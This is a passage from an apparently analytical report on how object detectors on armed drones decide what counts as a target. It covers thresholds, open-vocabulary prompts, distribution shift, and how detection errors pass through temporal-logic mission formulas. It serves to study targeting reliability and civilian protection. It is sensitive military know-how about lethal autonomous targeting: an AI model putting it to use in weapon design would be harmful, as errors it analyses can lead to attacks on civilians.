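For each candidate box, the trained network computes a score between 0 and 1 for every class on the list. Training adjusts the weights so that a class's score is high where annotators drew a box with that name and low elsewhere. In one common design, the scores for all the classes plus one for "background" must add up to 1, so raising one score lowers the total of the others. If engineers add "tractor" to such a list and train on good examples, the detector will tend to stop labelling tractors as "truck". Which objects count as a "truck" therefore depends partly on the other classes on the list.

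The confidence threshold turns the detector's score into true or false. The table shows how one detector classifies five objects at three thresholds. All the numbers are invented.

| Object | Score for "vehicle" | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck in the open | 0.91 | true | true | true |
| Tractor | 0.71 | true | true | false |
| Shipping container | 0.55 | true | false | false |
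| Army truck under trees | 0.48 | true | false | false |
| Pile of crates | 0.22 | false | false | false |

Suppose the commander meant the two army trucks. With the threshold at 0.80, the drone can attack only one of them, and at 0.60 it can attack that truck and the tractor. Any threshold low enough to include the truck under the trees also includes the tractor and the container. No threshold selects exactly the two trucks, because moving it does not change how the detector ranks the objects.

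Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best result on test images of the listed classes, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025). That test doesn't account for the harm a mistake would do, so a threshold that suits traffic counts may be much too low for an attack. The same threshold also means different things in different detectors. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used four detectors to label cars automatically in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. They treated a car label as reliable if it scored above 0.7 on two of the detectors, but required a score above 0.95 on the other two.

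Detectors often return several boxes for one object, and many use non-maximum suppression to remove the duplicates. The software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next highest box that remains. This can delete correct boxes when vehicles are parked close together. The effect on the running formula is small, because the top-scoring box is always kept and one box is enough to make "vehicle" true.

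How the software removes duplicate boxes can matter a great deal when two classes are involved. Suppose one object gets a "truck" box at 0.64 and an "ambulance" box at 0.62, with the threshold at 0.60 (again, invented numbers). If the software removes duplicates only within each class, both propositions are true and the ambulance safeguard blocks the attack. If it removes them across classes, only "truck" remains and the safeguard doesn't block the attack. Liezenga and colleagues note that some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10 and the DETR family, skip this step. In those detectors, training determines which duplicate remains.

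The last step is tracking, in which software links boxes from successive frames and treats them as one object. A typical rule might make "vehicle" true of an object when it passes the threshold in three of the last five frames. This rule excludes a container that scores 0.62 in only one frame because of a shadow. It also keeps "vehicle" true of a truck for a moment after the truck drives behind a building. If a civilian car then comes out on the other side, the tracker may link it to the truck's earlier boxes.

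### Objects that are not on the list

A detector trained on a closed list can report only the names on that list, but it can give those names to objects that aren't on it. For example, it can label a tractor as a truck if the list has no tractor class. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows two existing detectors labelling a goat as a cow, and a giraffe as various listed animals, including cow, sheep, dog and horse.

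These mistakes follow from how the network learns. It learns to treat a kind of unlisted object as background if such objects often appear in the training photographs without a box. If they never appear there, their scores depend on the features they share with the listed classes. A goat, for example, shares many features with a cow. Whether a combine harvester can trigger "vehicle" may therefore depend on whether the training photographs include farmland at harvest time.

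Some researchers train detectors to label objects "unknown". A mission formula could use this label to forbid attacks on anything unknown. The 2024 paper's detector gives the goat and the giraffe this label, but it sometimes reports unknown objects where there is no object.

### New places, seasons and cameras

The earlier example of a truck that scores lower in the rain illustrates distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. Researchers usually measure its effect using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right, over all thresholds.

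With funding from the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang and colleagues trained four vehicle detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn in New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah. Both sets had the same resolution, but the New Zealand photographs show mainly town cars on well-ordered roads, while the Utah photographs include many off-road vehicles on sand and rock. A detection counted if its centre lay within 1.5 metres of the vehicle's centre.

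In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for infrared images on three drone datasets, captured mostly from 40 to 120 metres up. It scored 63.3 on unseen images from those datasets. They then tested it on two new datasets, one with a similar view and one captured from only 5 to 20 metres up.

| What changed | Score without training on the new conditions | Score with training on them |
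|---|---|---|
| Region, New Zealand to Utah (Fang and colleagues) | 53.1 to 63.2 | At least 25.7 points higher for each detector |
| Infrared dataset with a similar view (Eker and colleagues) | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| Infrared dataset flown much lower (Eker and colleagues) | 25.6 | 52.3 |

The last column is the baseline for comparison, because some test sets are harder than others. A detector trained for the low flights reached only 52.3, so the shift accounts for about 27 points of the shortfall there, not all of it. Eker and colleagues use a strict score that penalises badly placed boxes, even though a badly placed box on a real truck still makes "vehicle" true. The scoring in the Utah test was more forgiving about position, but the loss was about as large.

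The effect of snow is harder to isolate. In *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a small detector on drone video from northern Sweden. It scored 61.3 on two unseen videos, one with almost no snow and one with 5 to 10 centimetres of fresh snow. In a second set-up, tested only on the snowier video, it scored 46.6, finding 45% of the vehicles, and 54% of its boxes were correct. Snow may not explain the whole drop, because the second set-up also used different training frames and the snowier video was filmed from higher up.

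*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it uses computer-generated scenes in matching clear and bad-weather versions, though its targets are drones in flight rather than ground vehicles. Snow raised the share of missed targets by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false detections hardly changed. At least in that test, bad weather removed targets from the predicate's extension and added little to it.

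*More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) compares detector performance on drone images taken from 30, 60 and 100 metres at two camera tilts. Performance generally fell as the drone went higher, and several detectors did much better at one tilt than at the other.

Of these, Liezenga and colleagues provide the most direct public test for military vehicles. The team, which included researchers from several European arms companies, used 3,316 frames of tanks, other armoured vehicles, civilian vehicles and people, filmed in France and Norway. The footage isn't public, so it could not have been in the training data of any of the civilian-trained detectors. The best of them scored 29.3. On a stricter score, no detector got above 10 for small objects seen from the air. These results are poor, but they don't measure shift alone, because many of the objects were small or partly hidden, and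 nobody reported the score of a detector trained on the same footage. The detectors also lost points on some tanks because the annotators had included the gun barrel in the box and the detectors had not.

Engineers can recover part of such losses. Fang and colleagues generated artificial pictures of Utah and raised their four scores to between 68.8 and 75.4. Eker and colleagues turned colour photographs into artificial infrared ones, and one version of their method scored 60.1 and 38.4 on the two new datasets. Both approaches need photographs of the new conditions, which an armed force may not have before the first flight. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) covers software that detects a shift after deployment, including on computers small enough to carry on board.

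An enemy can also create a shift on purpose. A successful decoy adds an object the commander did not mean to the extension, and successful camouflage removes one the commander did mean. A textbook on automatic target recognition from SPIE, the optics society, warns that simple designs can fail spectacularly when an enemy tries to defeat them.

### The case for a frozen network

In the Utah test, each detector applied exactly the function it had learned in New Zealand. This is the main argument that a closed-list detector keeps the target class fixed. Once engineers freeze the weights and settings, the same image produces the same output throughout a mission, and nobody can widen the class by typing a new word. By contrast, a soldier with orders to look for vehicles might become less careful after ten hours, or more willing to shoot after a comrade's death.

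The argument is sound within limits, and in the terms used earlier, a frozen detector's target class is fixed in rule. This is useful in practice because test results remain valid as long as conditions resemble those of the test, and after an accident investigators can run the same images through the same network.

For the argument to hold, engineers have to freeze more than the weights. The conversion of class names, the threshold, the overlap setting and the tracker are all part of the rule. So is the software that resizes each camera frame before the network receives it. A technician who lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 has changed the target class without touching the network. (Whether a specification can record all of this is a separate matter.)

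A fixed rule is also less useful when nobody can determine its boundary from the weights and testers can only try images. Testing a detector on a thousand photographs of tractors would show how often it labels similar tractors "vehicle" from those angles. If none of the photographs included a tractor towing a water tank, the test would provide little evidence about how the detector would label one. An officer who approves a frozen detector is therefore approving a fixed boundary without anyone knowing exactly where it lies.

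### Retraining and compression

Few detectors stay frozen for long, since poor results in new conditions are a good reason to retrain. Retraining can add vehicles to the extension from one viewpoint and remove them from another. Liezenga and colleagues retrained their civilian detectors on VisDrone, which shows streets from above. One model's score on military footage from the air rose from 17.5 to 27.1, while its score on footage from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9.

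Retraining a detector on new data doesn't have to make it worse on the old data. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the new datasets, the score on the old ones rose from 63.3 to 63.8. But a small error can spoil an update. In their worst result, an image generator had shifted the vehicles slightly in its artificial pictures while the bounding boxes stayed in place. A detector trained with those pictures scored 46.3 on the first new dataset, down from 50.8 without them. Any such update changes the rule for what counts as the target class but keeps the class name, so lawyers ask whether it needs a new legal review.

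Compression also changes the rule, though less obviously. A drone's computer has limited memory and power, so engineers often shrink a network after training. They may store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or delete the weights that seem to matter least (pruning). Either change alters the scores slightly. If the threshold is 0.60, an object that scored 0.61 before compression might score 0.59 after it (invented numbers), and the detector would no longer count it as a vehicle.

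Compression can change which objects a detector finds without changing its average accuracy. If the compressed detector loses ten trucks that it used to find and finds ten others that it used to miss, the share of trucks it finds stays the same, even though the result has changed for twenty of them. A laboratory test of the full-sized network therefore tests a slightly different rule from the one the drone will use. To find out what the drone will treat as a vehicle, testers have to run the compressed version, with its final settings, on the hardware that will fly.

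## What changes when the target is named in words at run time?

An open-vocabulary detector makes the operator's wording part of the targeting rule, along with the weights and the threshold, whereas engineers settle a closed-list detector's classes before the flight.

### How a word selects a box

An open-vocabulary detector turns both the words and the regions of an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training on captioned pictures adjusts the network so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. At run time the detector compares the vector for the operator's words with the vector for each region. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, use a common measure for this, cosine similarity:

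s(b, p) = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

Here b is a region, p is the prompt (the words the operator typed), and v and t are their vectors. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, (4, 3) for the region and (3, 4) for the prompt "truck". Then v · t is 24, each vector has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If the vector for "boat" were (−3, 4), its similarity to the region would be 0. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which objects a word will match.

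Detectors typically rescale the similarity to a confidence score between 0 and 1. As with a closed list, the proposition is true when at least one region's score reaches the threshold θ. The mission formula contains only the proposition's name, while p and θ are in the detector's settings.

Some detectors, including the widely used open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO, score each image region against each token (a word or part of a word) in a phrase, then take the average or maximum of those scores (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *SL-Ground*). If the software takes the maximum, a tractor could match "military vehicle" because it scores highly for "vehicle" alone. Li and colleagues built a version that turns the whole phrase into one vector instead.

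No labelling guide covers every word an operator might type. Many of these detectors also train on labelled boxes, so the guides still have some influence. Beyond that, which objects match a word depends on how the many people who captioned the training pictures happened to use it.

### Three target classes from one network

The table shows how one frozen detector might score five objects under three prompts. All the numbers are invented.

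| Object | "vehicle" | "military vehicle" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Army truck in the open | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Army truck under trees | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Delivery truck | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Green tractor | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

At a threshold of 0.60, "vehicle" covers everything except the truck under the trees. "Military vehicle" excludes the delivery truck, as the commander would presumably want, but still includes the tractor. "Truck" covers the three trucks, including the delivery truck.

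The detector counts the truck under the trees as a "truck" but not as a "vehicle". Every truck is a vehicle, and an engineer might well rely on that when writing a formula, but the detector computes the two scores separately and nothing guarantees that they will be consistent. Li and colleagues found a strong case of this with photographs of cars. After training on the names of 189 car models, their detector scored 86.0 in average precision at naming the model but 5.8 at naming the body type, such as sedan or SUV, even though each model's name includes the body type.

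The word in the prompt determines which objects the predicate covers. In *DASH* (2025), for example, OWLv2, a detector from Google, did not report trucks or vans when prompted with "Car". Many people use the word that way too, so this is hardly an error. But an officer who added "ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES NOT car)" to protect civilian traffic would leave vans unprotected.

The target class may also change while the formula and its proof stay the same, as with the overnight change of weights. Suppose the proposition is called "target" and the settings file contains the prompt "military vehicle". If an operator changes the prompt to "vehicle", the delivery truck becomes a permitted target.

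### Different words for the same thing

Changing "vehicle" to "truck" changes the meaning of the order, but a detector's results often change even when the new wording means the same thing, and they shouldn't. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) took 30 classes from each of two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and LVIS, and wrote several equivalent prompts for each class, using plurals, synonyms and phrases such as "a photo of a bicycle". They treated broader words separately. If the class is "bicycle" and the prompt is "vehicle", a box around a bus is a correct answer, so they did not count it as an error caused by wording. They then measured the difference in average precision between the best and worst equivalent prompts.

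| Detector | Average over prompts (COCO) | Best minus worst (COCO) | Best minus worst (LVIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 75.2 | 23.4 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 19.8 | 12.2 |
| YOLO-World | 75.8 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| OWLv2 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World have almost the same average on COCO, so a buyer who compared only averages would miss how much more the wording matters for Grounding DINO. On 343 cars, the gap between wordings for the class "car" was 47.4 points for Grounding DINO, 15.4 for YOLO-World and 9.8 for OWLv2.

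These gaps should be discounted somewhat, because they compare extremes and so grow with the number of prompts. With two random prompts per class, Grounding DINO's average gap on COCO falls to 9.5 points. Whether the prompts are equivalent is also debatable, since the two people who rated them agreed on this no better than chance. When Thakur and Singhal kept only the prompts that both raters had accepted independently, OWL-ViT's gap on COCO fell from 19.8 to 7.7 points, but Grounding DINO's was still 22.4.

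The threshold makes sensitivity to wording worse for a mission formula, because it can turn a difference in score into a difference in truth value. In one photograph, OWL-ViT drew the same box around the same person for "human" and for "person", with scores of 0.087 and 0.199. At a threshold of 0.10, the proposition is false for "human" and true for "person".

Deka and colleagues studied software that has to choose one object rather than apply a threshold. A closed-list detector first found all the people in a photograph, and a second network then picked the one that best matched a prompt. "A person" and "a human" led to different people in 17% of 263 photographs, and "a person" and "a pedestrian" in 24%. Their headline figure, an average of 2.11 different choices across six prompts, is less informative because the six include "a woman" and "a boy with a hat", which should select different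 people. Every detector tested in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) also gave results that depended strongly on the prompt, even among similar generic prompts.

One remedy is to run several wordings and combine the results. Thakur and Singhal tried a method that favours boxes found under many of the prompts. Compared with the average single prompt, it raised Grounding DINO's score on LVIS by 5.0 points but lowered OWLv2's by 2.4. The method also needs one detector pass per wording, which is a lot of computation for a drone. Deka and colleagues found that averaging the scores often moved the choice to a nondescript region that fitted every prompt moderately well.

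### Narrow descriptions

Naming the target in words appeals to commanders mainly because it lets them ask for something narrower than "vehicle". Detectors are much worse at finding these narrower targets than at finding ordinary classes.

The FG-OVD benchmark tests whether a detector can tell the correct description of an object from wrong ones that change attributes such as colour or material. According to *GUIDED* (2026), the number of changed attributes falls from three to one as the test gets harder. Grounding DINO scores 62.5 on the easiest level and 17.0 on the hardest, so it often fails to reject a description with one wrong attribute, such as "grey van" for a white van. Researchers are closing this gap quickly. *DSAA* (2026) describes an addition to Grounding DINO that raises its average over the benchmark by 20.5 points without hurting its performance on ordinary classes, and Li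 and colleagues' fine-tuned detector reaches 53.5 on the hardest level.

Subtypes are harder still without special training. Li and colleagues tested three versions of a detector on their car photographs before training them on any of the labels. The best scored 9.6 on body type, and none scored above 1.0 on brand or model. After training on the labels, their own version scored between 86.0 and 92.8, but its score on everyday objects fell from 48.8 to between 24.9 and 30.5, depending on which labels they had used. Engineers can therefore teach a detector fine distinctions in advance, but it loses some of its ability to recognize other objects named at run time.

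*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe et al., 2025), from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, reports the same difficulty with military vehicles. YOLO-World gave unfamiliar vehicles very low scores even when the prompt named them correctly. A similar or even wrong name could still produce the right box, with a score on the order of 0.01 or 0.001. Changing the other keywords in the prompt also shifted the scores, which made it hard to choose a threshold.

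The researchers replaced the specific names with a single prompt, "vehicle". They then had a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, name the object in each box. With a list of possible names and an instruction to reason step by step, the best model at 1,000 metres named 73.7% of military vehicles correctly, and the best at 3,000 to 5,000 metres named 36.4%. In a simulated scene with bad weather, one model labelled a tank as a boat and gave its curved hull and the surrounding water as reasons. The newest models tested date from 2024. Current ones would probably do better, but a large model is slow and hard to carry on a drone.

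This design moves the targeting decision from the detector to the second model. The detector receives the word "vehicle", and the second model determines whether the object is a tank. Anyone who wanted to know the target class would have to examine the instructions to both models.

### Names of things that are not there

A drone on patrol spends most of its time over places with no target, so it matters what a detector does when the named object is absent. In a small test on 100 photographs, Thakur and Singhal asked OWL-ViT only for classes that were absent according to the labels. Of 17,947 such queries, 649 (3.6%) returned at least one box with a score of 0.10 or more. For 176 of the 2,799 pairs of a photograph and an absent class, some wordings of the prompt produced a box and equivalent ones did not.

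OWL-ViT is one of the weaker detectors in the study and 0.10 is a low threshold, so a better detector with a higher threshold might do much better. Some objects counted as absent may also have been present but unlabelled. Still, the photographs were ordinary ones, and nobody was trying to deceive the detector.

Software that picks the best match is riskier than software with a threshold. In the design that Deka and colleagues tested, the network always selects one box, however poorly it matches the description. If a drone's software had to select the object in view that looked most like a military vehicle, and the view contained only three tractors, it would select a tractor.

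### The view from above

Most captioned pictures are taken from the ground. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five detectors on 3,592 aerial and satellite images with 80 object classes, without training them on any such images. The best, OWLv2, found 21,408 of the 86,558 labelled objects and produced 47,058 false detections, more than two for every correct one.

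The other words in the prompt strongly affected how many objects the detector found. When Tsourveloudis gave Grounding DINO all 80 class names at once, it found 218 objects. When he gave it only the names of classes that were in the image, one at a time, it found 3,409. An operator couldn't do this in practice, because they don't know in advance what is in the image, but the comparison shows that an officer who adds classes to a watch list can make the detector miss objects it would otherwise have found. Adding "Aerial view of" to each name left the target classes the same but cut false detections from 2,233 to 160 and correct ones from 3,409 to 2,014.

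The scores understate how well a detector might work in the drone's formula. The 80 classes include "vehicle", "passenger car", "small car" and "pickup truck", so a detector can lose marks for giving a car the wrong one of these names, even when that name would be enough to make "vehicle" true. The test also left out open-vocabulary detectors that researchers have trained on aerial images. It does show that a general-purpose model is a poor choice for the job without training on aerial images.

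### Robots that combine LTL with open vocabulary

Roboticists already connect models like these to mission formulas. The most complete recent example is Salanova, Morilla and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments*. Their simulated robot enters a house it has no map of, with a mission in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite sequences. Each proposition consists of an object category and a length of time, and it is true once the robot has stayed close to such an object for that long. The category can be any noun. One of their examples is a robot that has to take sheets from the washing machine and change the bed without disturbing people on the sofa:

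EVENTUALLY (washing_machine AND EVENTUALLY bed) AND ALWAYS NOT sofa

The required times, 10 units at the washing machine and 90 at the bed, are left out here.

As the robot moves, it sends selected camera frames to Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model. The model lists the household objects in each frame, giving each a noun, a bounding box and a confidence score. The software discards objects that score below 0.65, uses depth measurements to place the rest on a map, and stores them in a scene graph, whose nodes are objects and rooms. If the graph already contains an object with the same name within 2.5 metres, the software treats the two as one. It averages their positions, adds one to the count of sightings and keeps the higher confidence score.

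Because the software keeps the higher confidence, an object's confidence can rise with further sightings but never fall. Suppose the model labels a pile of cushions a sofa with confidence 0.70 in one frame and 0.50 in each of the next nine. The software discards the nine weaker sightings before merging, so the graph contains a sofa with confidence 0.70. The count of sightings would show that only one frame supports the label, but the formulas that rank the robot's next destinations use the confidence and not the count. This is reasonable for a household robot, which loses a minute if it drives to the wrong furniture.

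Salanova and colleagues write that the robot does not have the true values of the propositions, so the system estimates them from the scene graph. In the notation used earlier, the planner works with L' rather than L. The researchers did have the true positions of the objects in their simulated houses and used them to judge whether a mission had succeeded.

Salanova and colleagues ran 180 missions, 36 of each of five types. Success ranged from 63.9% for missions with two separate pairs of ordered visits to 80.6% for finding a single object and for ordered visits with one object to avoid. A planner given the true map completed every mission. Of the 45 unsuccessful runs, 43 ended without finding the objects in the mission, which they attribute mainly to perception. The other two came too close to a forbidden object that was not yet in the graph. No run visited objects in the wrong order, so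 the temporal logic worked as intended.

For a weapon, one would want more detail on those 43 runs, because the published categories don't separate objects the model never reported from different objects it reported under the right name. A household robot fails the mission either way, but on the drone the first error lets a truck go and the second hits a market stall. The two avoidance failures carry over more directly, since "ALWAYS NOT sofa" has the same form as a rule that protects ambulances, and such a rule protects only the ambulances the system has already recognised.

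In *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the detector recognises a fixed list of classes, but users can refer to objects in their own words. A language model replaces each object in the user's instruction with the identifier of a class on the robot's map, which contains only classes from that list. The model then writes a short program that outputs the LTL formula. On three sets of instructions, about 99% or more of the translations were correct. In 45 tests, a real robot carried out all 35 explicit instructions and 7 of 10 vague ones, such as a remark about having no date on Valentine's Day and wanting to watch a film.

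| System | How a noun in the order reaches an object | What a new noun requires |
|---|---|---|
| Quartey and colleagues (the plush-toy robot) | An open-vocabulary detector takes the phrase as its prompt | Nothing |
| Salanova and colleagues | A vision-language model names the objects in view, and the planner looks for the noun among those names | Nothing |
| Rabiei and colleagues | A language model swaps the noun for a class on a fixed list | A class on the list that is close enough, or a new detector |

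A fixed list of classes lets an officer see when translation has broadened an order. Suppose an officer orders an attack on a "technical", a pickup with a mounted gun, and the nearest class on the list is "truck". The translated order contains "truck", so the officer can see that it covers more vehicles than intended and object. With an open-vocabulary detector, "technical" stays in the formula unchanged, so the formula looks right even if the detector applies the word to other vehicles.

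In *From Language to Logic*, Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026) propose a design that keeps more of the uncertainty. One sample rule forbids flying over red flowers but permits flying over others. An open-vocabulary model scores how well each pixel matches each label, and the planner multiplies each score by the penalty for flying over that kind of ground, then adds the results. A patch that is half likely to be forbidden gets about half the penalty, and the path can bend around it. This suits navigation because a route can be a little longer. An attack either happens or doesn't, so the software must at some point turn the score into a yes or a no. The design is also untested so far, and it relies on color alone to tell red flowers from others.

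### Narrower orders, movable classes

The case for open vocabulary is that a fixed list of classes often forces the order to be too broad. If a commander wants to target only armoured vehicles but the list has only "vehicle", every farm truck is in the target class too. An open-vocabulary detector lets the operator write "armoured vehicle" instead. The operator can also add protected classes that the engineers never thought of, such as "school bus" or "vehicle with a red cross", on the same day that someone realises they are needed. An officer who cannot interpret a file of weights can still read the prompt and point out that its wording is wrong.

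All of this depends on the detector's matches following the narrower wording, and the results on attributes and subtypes suggest they often won't. If the detector matches "armoured vehicle" mostly on "vehicle", the class it detects is as broad as before, but the order now looks careful. That is arguably worse than an openly broad order, because the officer has less reason to add other limits.

The second problem is that the class becomes so easy to change. An operator who has searched for "military vehicle" for an hour without a detection can switch to "vehicle" in a few seconds, and nobody has to retrain or test anything. A technician can loosen a closed-list detector almost as quickly by lowering its threshold, but that only extends the class further down the same ranking of objects, whereas a new word replaces the ranking. In the invented table, any threshold for "military vehicle" low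 enough to admit the delivery truck also admits the army truck under the trees, but under "vehicle" the delivery truck scores highest.

Test results are also specific to the wording tested. Suppose a team has shown, with a few hundred labelled images, that a detector is reliable for "military vehicle". Because prompts that mean the same thing can score 20 points apart, this result is weak evidence about "armoured vehicle" and almost none about "truck with a mounted gun". An armed force could test a short list of phrases and lock the software to them, together with the threshold and any other words in the prompt. The class would then be fixed by rule again, as it is with a frozen closed-list detector. Adding a phrase would require new testing but no retraining, and who has the authority to approve one is a legal question. The operator would lose the freedom to describe a target that nobody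 had anticipated, which was the main reason for choosing an open vocabulary.

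## How do detection errors pass through a temporal formula?

Every detector makes mistakes, and how much harm each one does depends partly on the formula. Suppose the controller for the running formula, "(loiter AND NOT engage) UNTIL (vehicle AND engage)", attacks as soon as "vehicle" is true, as the formula permits. One false "vehicle" then triggers an attack and moves the automaton from "waiting" to "done", and correct detections in later frames cannot reverse either. A missed truck, by contrast, usually only delays the attack.

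### Until, always and not

EVENTUALLY needs its condition to be true only once, and UNTIL needs the same of its right side, so a single false report can satisfy either one. ALWAYS fails permanently if its condition is false at a single step. NOT swaps the effects of false reports and missed detections.

| Formula | Effect of one false report | Effect of one missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| EVENTUALLY vehicle | The formula counts as satisfied, with or without a vehicle | A delay, unless the detector misses every vehicle |
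| ALWAYS NOT ambulance | The formula counts as violated, though no ambulance was there | An ambulance goes unnoticed at that step |
| ALWAYS (engage IMPLIES vehicle) | At the step of the attack, it permits an attack on something else | At the step of the attack, it forbids an attack on a real vehicle |

Suppose the commander adds a guard to protect ambulances:

(loiter AND NOT engage) UNTIL (vehicle AND NOT ambulance AND engage)

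An ambulance is a vehicle, so when one is in view, only the guard "NOT ambulance" prevents an attack. If the detector misses the ambulance in one frame, the guard is true and the drone may attack. If the detector mistakes a truck for an ambulance, the only effect is that the drone does not attack the truck.

So only two of the four possible errors, a false "vehicle" and a missed "ambulance", can turn a forbidden attack into a permitted one. If the detector never makes either error, every flight that completes the mission under the estimated labels also completes it under the true ones, no matter how many trucks the detector misses or ambulances it falsely reports. This again assumes correct labels for the drone's own actions. Engineers should therefore set a high threshold for "vehicle" and a low one for "ambulance", rather than a single threshold for all classes like the 0.60 in earlier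 examples.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, found a similar conflict in a simulated car. The car had to stop beside a pavement if a pedestrian stood on it, and keep going if the pavement was empty or held another object. A classifier that detected more of the real pedestrians but also reported more false ones made the car more likely to obey the first rule and less likely to obey the second.

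Another remedy is to stop treating a missing detection as proof of absence. *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2019) uses a logic in which "NOT p" is true only if the probability that p is false is high. If the required probability is 95%, an object with a 40% chance of being an ambulance would make neither "ambulance" nor "NOT ambulance" true, so the guard would block the attack. The paper's planner can also choose movements that reduce its uncertainty. But the method assumes bell-shaped noise around measured quantities such as position, which is a poor model of a network that confuses two classes.

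### Errors that come frame by frame

Suppose the detector gives a false "vehicle" in one of every 10,000 frames, processes five frames a second, and loiters for 20 minutes over an area without vehicles. (All the numbers in this calculation and the next three are invented.) It processes 6,000 frames. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one frame makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one false trigger is

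1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^6000 ≈ 45%

A detector that is right in 99.99% of frames would therefore start a false attack on nearly half of such flights. After 40 minutes, the chance of a false attack would be 70%.

Requiring three positive frames in a row almost removes this risk. The chance that three given frames are all wrong is one in a trillion, and a run of three can start at about 6,000 points in the flight, so the chance of such a run during the flight is about six in a billion. The requirement adds a delay of 0.4 seconds.

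### Errors that belong to objects

That result assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which describes detector errors poorly. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that misclassifies a shipping container as a truck in one frame will probably do so again in the next.

Suppose instead that the drone passes thirty objects that look somewhat like vehicles. Each has a 2% chance of being one that the detector misreads in every frame. The chance of at least one false trigger is

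1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

The risk is the same as before, but now neither the three-frame rule nor a thirty-frame rule would reduce it. A second lap past the same objects at the same angle adds no risk, whereas with independent errors every extra minute adds some.

Counting wrong frames doesn't distinguish these cases. If each look-alike stays in view for 50 frames, the detector produces an average of 30 false frames per flight, or 0.5% of the total. An engineer who measured that rate and assumed errors were independent would calculate that the three-frame rule cuts the risk to less than 0.1% per flight, when it would still be 45%. Testers therefore need to count objects, because a thousand frames of one container provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

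The guard has the same weakness. Suppose an ambulance is in view for 50 frames, and the detector reports "vehicle" in every frame but misses "ambulance" 5% of the time. The table gives the chance that the drone attacks the ambulance.

| When the drone attacks | If misses are independent | If the detector misses 5% of ambulances in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| In the first frame with "vehicle" and without "ambulance" | 92% | 5% |
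| After three such frames in a row | 0.6% | 5% |
| After three such frames, if the detector has never reported this object as an ambulance | 0.01% | 5% |

The figure in the first row is high because the drone has 50 chances to make the mistake, and making it once is enough. The placement of the three-frame rule also matters. If engineers apply it to "ambulance" itself, the proposition becomes true only after three detections in a row. This makes the guard worse, because the rule reduces false alarms by adding missed detections, and a missed detection makes "not ambulance" true when it should be false. With independent misses, the guard would be off about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

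Trackers can provide the memory that a guard needs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a self-driving car whose tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash with the stopped car ahead. Nine independent misses in a row would be extremely rare with a decent detector, but an object that the detector never recognises doesn't enter the tracker.

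Software that monitors the detector during flight can also miss persistent errors. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), such a monitor has no true labels to compare with, so one of its methods is to check whether the detector's output is consistent over time. This check can catch a label that flickers, but it would miss a container that the detector steadily reports as a truck, because the output is consistent.

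Real detectors fall between the two models, because some misreadings come and go as the drone circles and the angle and light change. Frame rules are useful for those misreadings, but they don't justify multiplying small error probabilities as if the frames were independent.

### When real targets are rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong in most of the reports it makes. Suppose an armed force flies 1,000 missions, each over thirty look-alikes, and a single real target is present on 100 of them. The detector recognises 95% of the targets and misreads 2% of the look-alikes. It therefore makes 95 true reports and 600 false ones, and Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reported object is a target:

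P(target | report) = (0.95 × 100) / (0.95 × 100 + 0.02 × 30,000) ≈ 14%

The detector correctly classifies 98% of the objects the drone passes, yet about six in seven of its reports are false. An officer who had to approve each attack would need to reject most of what the software proposed. Over a road with thirty army trucks and thirty look-alikes, about 98% of the same detector's reports would be correct. The network and the formula are the same in both places, but the share of real targets, called the base rate, differs. It depends on where and when the drone flies, which the commander partly controls. This is one reason to weight errors by how often each input occurs in use, as Bensalem and colleagues do.

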